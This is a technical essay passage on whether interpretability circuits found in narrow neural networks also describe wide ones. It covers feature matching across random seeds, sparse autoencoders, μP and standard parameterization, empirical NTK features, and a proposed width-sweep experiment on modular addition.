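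Comparing features directly is harder still, because two networks can store the same features along different directions. Suppose one network represents "plural" by the direction (1, 0) and "past tense" by (0, 1). In another network, the space is rotated by 90 degrees, so "plural" lies along (0, 1) and "past tense" along (−1, 0). Comparing coordinates would match "plural" in the second network with "past tense" in the first. Rotating the second space back makes both features match.

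A transformer's residual stream allows such rotations. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* tested their effect with sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions and represent each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers often treat the dictionary entries as features.

The experiment used nine Pythia models, each with 70 million parameters and a different random seed. A dictionary trained on one model usually failed on the others. In the later layers, its reconstructions were less accurate than always predicting the average activation. The researcher then ran the same text through two models and computed the single rotation that best aligned their activations. After this rotation, the dictionary captured 85% to 99% of the variation in the other model's activations. The rotations looked like random draws from all possible rotations of a 512-dimensional space.

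The high reconstruction scores are weaker evidence of shared features than they appear. In a smaller test model from the same paper, the dictionary also scored 94% to 98% when reconstructing random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. A rotation that aligned only the mean and covariance could therefore restore much of the score.

A stricter test is whether each dictionary entry becomes active on the same words in both models. Rotation raised the average correlation from at most 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer. It therefore reveals a good deal of agreement, but many individual features still don't match.

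The paper also gives a reason for caution about a popular shortcut, which is to train a separate dictionary on each model and match their entries. Nearly all entries in the middle layers had a close match in the other dictionary, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9. This is hard to reconcile with a random rotation between the models, which would typically leave the best match among about 4,000 directions with a cosine below 0.2. The autoencoders may have started from the same random weights, and their directions may have barely moved during a short training run. The high similarity would then come from lazy training of the autoencoders and be weak evidence about the language models.

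All nine models had the same width. A rotation can't match a residual stream of 512 dimensions to one of 1,024. The nearest equivalent is to embed the smaller space in the larger one without changing lengths or angles, which leaves 512 dimensions of the larger model unmatched. A researcher would have to check whether those dimensions contain new features, further copies of old ones, or nothing the circuit uses, because the convergence of feature kernels across widths can't show which.

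Hidden neurons in the feed-forward blocks raise a different matching problem because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Reordering the neurons would leave the network's behaviour unchanged, but rotating this space would change it, so researchers can look for neurons that match one to one.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared neurons across five GPT-2 Small models trained from different seeds. They counted a neuron as universal if its activity correlated much more strongly with that of some neuron in another model than with anything in a randomly rotated version of the same layer. At the last checkpoint, 5.7% of neurons met this criterion, though the share ranged from 2.4% with a stricter threshold to 11.3% with a looser one. Switching off the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while switching off the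 non-universal ones reportedly had little effect. The latter result is surprising, because about 94% of the neurons are non-universal, and it needs replication.

If so few neurons match between networks of equal width, a low match rate between a narrow and a wide network would not show that width had changed anything. Researchers therefore need to compare networks of the same width trained from different seeds before they compare networks of different widths.

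### Shared dictionaries for different models

Researchers can train one dictionary for several models instead of matching separate dictionaries after training. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this for four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own translation into and out of the dictionary, so the models can have different widths. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variation as separate dictionaries did, and its entries correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of separate dictionaries matched after training.

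The dictionary was trained to reconstruct each model's activations from another's, which favours shared entries, so some of the agreement comes from the training objective. To reduce this concern, Ognev and colleagues selected the active entries separately for each model during testing, using only that model's activations. The same entries still tended to be active across models, and descriptions written for an entry in one model often fitted that entry in the others.

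*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) gives a stronger test on a model outside the dictionary's training data. It translated the activations of several models into a common space, then trained one dictionary there on Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3. The dictionary missed 13% to 15% of the variation in those four models and only 11% in OLMo, which was not in its training data. However, translating OLMo's activations into the common space may have already removed whatever was peculiar to OLMo.

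Features that match in direction can still have different effects on a model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compared dictionaries trained from different seeds on one vision model, DINOv2. It recommends removing each of two matched features and checking that the output changes in the same way. A larger share of pairs passed this check in layer 11 than in layer 6.

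Connections between features are harder to match than the features themselves. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) studied graphs of how features influence one another, again using dictionaries that differed only in their training runs. Pairing features one to one gave a graph score of 0.22. Describing each feature as a combination of a few features from the other dictionary raised the score to 0.57. A single feature in a narrow model's graph may therefore correspond to a combination of several features in a wide model's graph, and some of that splitting would occur even if both graphs described the same network.

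## What must be true for a narrow model's circuit to describe a wide one

Searching for matches between two trained models is unreliable, and a researcher often has full access only to the narrow one. Anyone who wants to conclude from its circuit that a wide model has the same one needs an argument, and the argument has five premises:

- The narrow model learned the features that the circuit uses.
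- The wide model also learns features, in the layers that the circuit would occupy.
- One scaling rule links the training of the two models.
- The narrow model is already wide enough for the task.
- The researcher compares the models at a level where they can match.

If one of these fails, the wide model may still have the circuit, but the narrow model gives little reason to expect it.

### Learned features at both widths

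Some of the structure in a trained network can be there before training. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) studied a network that learned addition modulo 29. Some of the waves in its Fourier circuit were already visible in its neural tangent kernel (NTK) before training, because of how the inputs encoded the numbers. Running the same analysis on the untrained network exposes such cases. This is easy to do for Pythia, because its developers released the weights from before the first training step.

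Some layers of the wide model may learn features while others hardly do. Under standard parameterization (SP), the layers that hardly learn are most likely to be the embeddings. Extra depth can cause a similar problem. *Don’t be lazy* (2025) compared ways of shrinking each layer's contribution to the residual stream as a transformer gets deeper. Only one, dividing each contribution by the number of layers, both let engineers reuse settings in deeper models and improved performance. Using maximal-update parameterization (μP) for width is therefore not enough when the larger model also has more layers.

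### One rule for both models

A researcher can test for a common rule by using μP to scale the narrow model's settings to the larger width, then comparing the results with the wide model's actual settings. The table shows this comparison for the learning rates of Pythia 410M and Pythia 1.4B, which have the same depth.

| Weights | Actual rate, width 1,024 | μP rate, width 2,048 | Actual rate, width 2,048 |
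|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |
| Hidden layers | 0.0003 | 0.00015 | 0.0002 |

The wider model's hidden layers use a learning rate one third higher than μP prescribes, and its embeddings use a rate one third lower. This mismatch is small, but it grows with the difference in width. If a single rate fell as 1/√n over a 16-fold increase in width, it would be four times too high for the hidden layers and four times too low for the embeddings.

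Even when the settings follow μP, training may not stay matched across widths. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (*Weight Decay may matter more than µP for Learning Rate Transfer*, 2026) point out that μP relies on strong assumptions about how a layer's inputs align with its weights and updates. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites recent evidence that copying settings under μP works mainly early in training, and that engineers must adjust weight decay for it to keep working longer.

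According to *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), nobody has proved, outside restricted settings, that the best learning rate transfers under μP. Small effects of width can build up over a long training run, particularly when the number of steps far exceeds the width, as it does even in the largest Pythia model.

Circuits that form early may be less affected by this problem. In most Pythia models, induction heads appeared in the first 1% of training. But attention heads can exchange roles later, so circuits that match across two widths early in training may not stay matched.

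### Enough width for the task

*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) offers an explanation of why the best learning rate under μP stabilizes at a smaller width than the learned function does. It splits a network's training progress into components. The leading components behave almost identically across widths and largely determine the best learning rate. The rest vary with width but have little effect on that rate.

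In one of the paper's experiments, the best learning rate at width 128 was also nearly optimal for much wider networks. But the narrower a network was, the fewer components it shared with the widest one, which had a width of 2,048.

A circuit for a common pattern probably belongs to the leading components, and one for a rare pattern to the rest, though the paper doesn't test this. A practical check is to train a second model twice as wide and look for the circuit again. If the circuit changes between widths 256 and 512, it is unsafe to assume that it describes a model of width 4,096. Both models need the full intended training, because narrow models can match wide ones at first and fall behind later.

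### A level where the models can match

Neuron-by-neuron comparison fails even between two networks of the same width. Averages such as the feature kernel can match, but they can also hide differences between attention heads. Claims about the algorithm, such as "the model finds the repeated name and suppresses it", are the most suitable to carry across widths. A researcher can test such a claim by changing the information each step should use and checking the effect on the answer, whichever heads carry out the step.

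An engineer can't determine from a claim about the algorithm alone which component of the wide model to monitor or edit. Someone still has to locate the circuit in the wide model, although knowing what to look for should make the search easier.

### Four pairs of models

The premises lead to different expectations for different pairs of models. The middle columns of this table give theoretical predictions, and the last column gives measurements. In every row, the step from features to whole circuits is an inference.

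| Narrow and wide model | Should persist | Should fade, or may differ | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in μP | Learned features in every layer, and the mix of neuron types | Individual neurons | Losses, logits, feature kernels and attention matrices |
| Both in SP, gradient descent with a rate proportional to 1/n | Structure present before training | Features that training adds | The highest stable learning rate, and its effect on feature movement |
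| Both in SP, tuned rates and cross-entropy loss | Features learned in later hidden layers | Learned embeddings and first-layer features | Feature movement in each layer of small image classifiers |
| Narrow in SP, wide in μP | The same as for two μP models, if the settings match at the narrow width | Potentially everything, if they don't | Weight-reading accuracy, for matched settings |

A narrow model's circuit is most likely to describe a wide one when both models use μP. *σTransfer* (2026) notes that μP networks approach a common limit as they widen. But the limit determines averages over neurons, and a circuit also depends on how particular components connect. A circuit that needs two different heads in one layer is more likely to survive if engineers widen the model by adding heads rather than enlarging them, because heads become more alike as they get larger.

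**If both models use SP with a learning rate inversely proportional to width**, a 16-fold increase in width should reduce feature movement under ordinary gradient descent 4-fold in the later hidden layers and 64-fold in the first. A circuit would weaken gradually as width grows, and could remain usable at any width used in practice. With Adam, which most language models use, the same learning rate slows the embeddings but not the hidden layers, so it would not make the network as a whole lazy.

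When both models use standard parameterization (SP) with tuned learning rates and cross-entropy loss, gradient descent under controlled divergence can keep the later layers learning at any width, but the embeddings become nearly random as width goes to infinity. Some circuits should tolerate that better than others. An induction head has to recognize that a word has occurred before, and random embeddings are good enough for this because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, which makes them easy to tell apart. The transformer version of the Fourier circuit starts from embeddings that encode each number as a set of waves. If the embeddings stayed random, a later layer would have to build those waves. This contrast is an inference from how the circuits work, and it would make a good test of the theory.

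A narrow network labelled SP and a wide one labelled μP can still belong to the same family because, as *μpscaling small models* (2026) notes, any trained model can serve as the base of a μP family. The narrow networks in Ma and colleagues' weight-reading experiments served as such a base. The theory supports no prediction about two models from different developers if they differ in data, depth and base settings.

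*μpscaling small models* also links two widths more closely by widening a trained model and then continuing to train it under μP. If the widening preserves the model's function by duplicating neurons, the wide model starts with copies of every circuit. Further training could still remove or replace those copies, so the researcher would need to check the circuit again at the end.

### Scaling rules in published model families

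At least some developers scale settings layer by layer, according to their own reports from 2025 and 2026. The clearest statement comes from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which says on its Falcon website that it used a customized version of μP across model sizes in its Falcon-H1 family of language models.

Falcon-H1 uses a customized version of μP. *Learnable Multipliers* (2026) reports that the model with 0.5 billion parameters has 35 extensively tuned μP multipliers. These constants affect how fast different parts of the model learn, so we can't infer its richness just from its use of μP. Falcon-H1 also combines attention with Mamba-style layers, for which the original μP recipe doesn't produce feature learning. A researcher would have to check whether the customized version does. The models in the family also differ in vocabulary and training data, so comparing them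 doesn't isolate the effect of width.

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes MetaP, a technique for setting each layer's learning rate and initial scale. Meta found that these settings transferred well across width, depth, batch size and amount of training data. MetaP resembles μP, but the announcement gives no formula and doesn't call it μP. The two models Meta released, Scout and Maverick, each use 17 billion parameters per token and differ mainly in their number of specialist subnetworks, so they are of little use for comparing a narrow model with a wide one.

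The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes searching for the best initial variance and learning rate for each layer in a small model of width 768, then scaling them for the full model using the ratio of the two widths. The scaling rules come from *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett et al., 2024), which found that layer-specific learning rates can improve on a single global rate under every parameterization it tested. Giving the embeddings their own learning rate can therefore keep their updates from becoming too small, even in a model with SP's initial weights.

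Circuit researchers should want narrow models like the width-768 one, because a stated rule connects it to the large model. If lawmakers adopted the proposal to make companies release small analogs of their large models, they could ask for this kind of model along with the rule.

New architectures also make it harder to interpret a report that a model used μP. Many recent language models use grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share some of their weights to save memory. Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived μP scaling for grouped-query attention in *GQA-μP*, to their knowledge for the first time. A developer who reported using μP with this kind of attention before then may have had no derived rule for that part of the model.

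Three model families are too few to show how common μP is. Developers of closed models seldom publish layer-by-layer settings, so an outside researcher usually can't check whether one rule links a large closed model to any smaller one.

### Whether lazier networks are easier to interpret

μP may not be the best scaling rule for developers who want models that are easier to understand. In a 2022 discussion on the Alignment Forum, Roberts and Yaida argued that it has a disadvantage for interpretability because neurons interact too strongly under μP for a theorist to start from independent neurons and add small corrections. Many of the tools in their book therefore don't work, including the method for writing down what a network has learned by the end of training.

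A critic on the forum replied that this predictability sacrifices too much, because a network becomes easier to predict only to the extent that its builders have impaired its ability to learn. The expansion is most accurate near the kernel limit, where networks do the least of the representation learning that worries safety researchers.

Roberts and Yaida answered that practical networks already work well at depth-to-width ratios of roughly 0.01 to 0.1, where they learn features. The error from stopping at the first correction is on the order of the ratio squared, or 0.0001 to 0.01. They also argued that the NTK parameterization was worth studying, regardless of which parameterization was better, because it was close to common practice.

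Their defence is reasonable for the networks their theory covers. It is weaker for real language models, because those often train at learning rates that let the logits grow with width, which violates an assumption of the expansion. Judging by the reports on Falcon-H1 and LongCat-Flash, the NTK parameterization is also a less natural description of current practice than it was in 2022. Still, the critic's argument shows only that an accurate theory of nearly lazy networks has limited value, and μP networks remain just as hard to analyze.

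Dmitry and Lauren argue that mean-field theory can predict the circuit that networks learn for modular addition. They say that kernel theories yield only memorizing solutions to this task, and that correction terms help only where the uncorrected kernel method already performs well. The circuit's Fourier waves do follow from a mean-field calculation, so Dmitry and Lauren suggest that theorists could have found the circuit without inspecting a trained network. Principles of Intelligence, the organization where they work, similarly says that researchers developed mean-field methods partly because older large-width theories couldn't explain deep, compositional behaviour.

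This is the most promising of the three positions for someone who studies circuits, but Dmitry and Lauren overstate the evidence. They call the theory of the modular-addition network complete and verified to very high precision. But Rubin and colleagues' tests on trained networks used a different task. Their calculation also describes each neuron in terms of frequencies from the start. The symmetry of modular addition suggests that choice, and there is no equally obvious choice for language.

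Dmitry and Lauren say that the theory works best for shallow mechanisms. Simon and colleagues hope that a physics-like theory of training will support interpretability, but they expect it to describe coarse averages and to break down in many small, handcrafted cases. Modular addition is one of these cases, so success there is little evidence of how well the theory would work on a language model.

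Dmitry and Lauren also reject the question of which regime a real model is in, because the regimes are defined only at infinite width. In a finite network, some mechanisms resemble the kernel limit and others resemble the mean-field limit. *generalization and infinite width*, a related post, treats the two limits as the ends of a continuous range. For a researcher studying a particular circuit, whether its features moved during training matters more than whether the whole model is lazy.

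### Finding features with a trained network's own kernel

Lin, who also works at Principles of Intelligence, applies the NTK, the main tool of lazy-network theory, to networks that are not lazy. Lin computes the NTK from a network's trained weights, which gives the empirical NTK. This is a table of similarities between every pair of inputs, repeated for each output. Lin then extracts its leading eigenvectors, the patterns across inputs that account for most of the kernel. Each eigenvector gives every input a score, so Lin can check whether the scores track a feature such as "the next word is a noun".

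In the modular-addition network, which had 512 hidden neurons, two blocks of 56 eigenvectors stood out. The first block matched the waves in the separate inputs, a and b, and already did so before training. It scored 27.5 for the waves in a, on a scale where 28 is a perfect match and random directions score about 1.8. The second block scored 26.5 for the waves in the sum a + b. That match was weak at the start and rose fastest around the time the network began to generalize.

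Lin also tested a small transformer that had learned to use only two of the 14 possible frequencies. In several of its layers, the leading eigenvectors matched the waves at those two frequencies almost perfectly.

The last test used Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google, and 1,024 short passages from children's stories. Lin compared the eigenvectors with principal components, a standard way to find the directions in which activations vary most. The eigenvectors identified 13 of 14 grammatical features better than the principal components did. Most of the gains were modest, such as 0.99 against 0.96 for nouns, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

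The method could help compare networks of different widths, although Lin doesn't use it that way. An eigenvector has one entry for each pair of input and output, so its length is the same in a narrow and a wide network that process the same inputs. The two can therefore be compared without first rotating one activation space onto the other. In modular addition, a fully lazy network would retain the waves in a and b at any width because it keeps its initial kernel. Only a match with the waves in a + b would suggest that a wide network had learned the circuit.

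Lin states that the results are correlational. They show that eigenvectors line up with known features, not that changing the network along those directions would change its behaviour. No theory guarantees that the method will work outside the lazy regime.

### An experiment that would settle more of this

A width sweep could test the predictions directly by taking a small transformer that has learned modular addition and widening it from a base width of 128 to 2,048. It would use three rules that coincide at the base width: SP with a learning rate proportional to 1/n, SP with the best learning rate found at each width, and μP. Depth, data and the number of training steps would stay fixed. Wider models would have more attention heads of the same size, so that head size doesn't become another difference between them.

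The table gives the predicted feature movement at width 2,048 as a multiple of the movement at width 128. It assumes that the best SP rate falls as 1/√n.

| Rule | Embeddings, gradient descent | Later layers, gradient descent | Embeddings, Adam | Later layers, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP, rate proportional to 1/n | 1/64 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1 |
| SP, tuned rate | 1/16 | 1 | 1/4 | Up to 4 |
| μP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

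Gradient descent gives the clearest contrast between the rules, and Adam is closer to how people train language models, so both are worth running. With five widths and five random seeds, each optimizer needs 65 training runs rather than 75, because the three rules share the five runs at the base width. Tuning the learning rates would take some additional runs.

The experimenters would save the initial weights and compare each layer's feature kernel before and after training. They would then test the circuit by intervention. Suppose a network relies on two frequencies. In the embedding of the number 5, they would replace only the part at those two frequencies with the corresponding part for 6. If the network uses the Fourier circuit, its answer should go up by one. The same change at two other frequencies should not have this effect. This test works at any width because it doesn't require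 matching neurons or heads.

A missing circuit might just not have formed yet, since lazier networks take longer to grok. Experimenters should therefore apply the test throughout training and extend some of the runs that fail it.

*Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) has already done much of the training for such a sweep in language models. It widened a 0.24-billion-parameter model by factors of two, four and eight, up to 8.02 billion parameters, at fixed depth and under both SP and μP. The best learning rate changed with width under SP but not under μP. The paper compares training loss and learning rates, but models like these would also be suitable for testing an induction circuit by intervention.

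If the circuit passed the test at width 2,048 under all three rules, the choice of scaling rule would matter less at practical widths than infinite-width theory suggests. If it passed only under μP, researchers would have good reason to ask which scaling rule a developer used before trusting a small model. A failure under μP despite matching feature kernels would be the most awkward result, because much of the existing evidence for consistency across widths consists of matching kernels.
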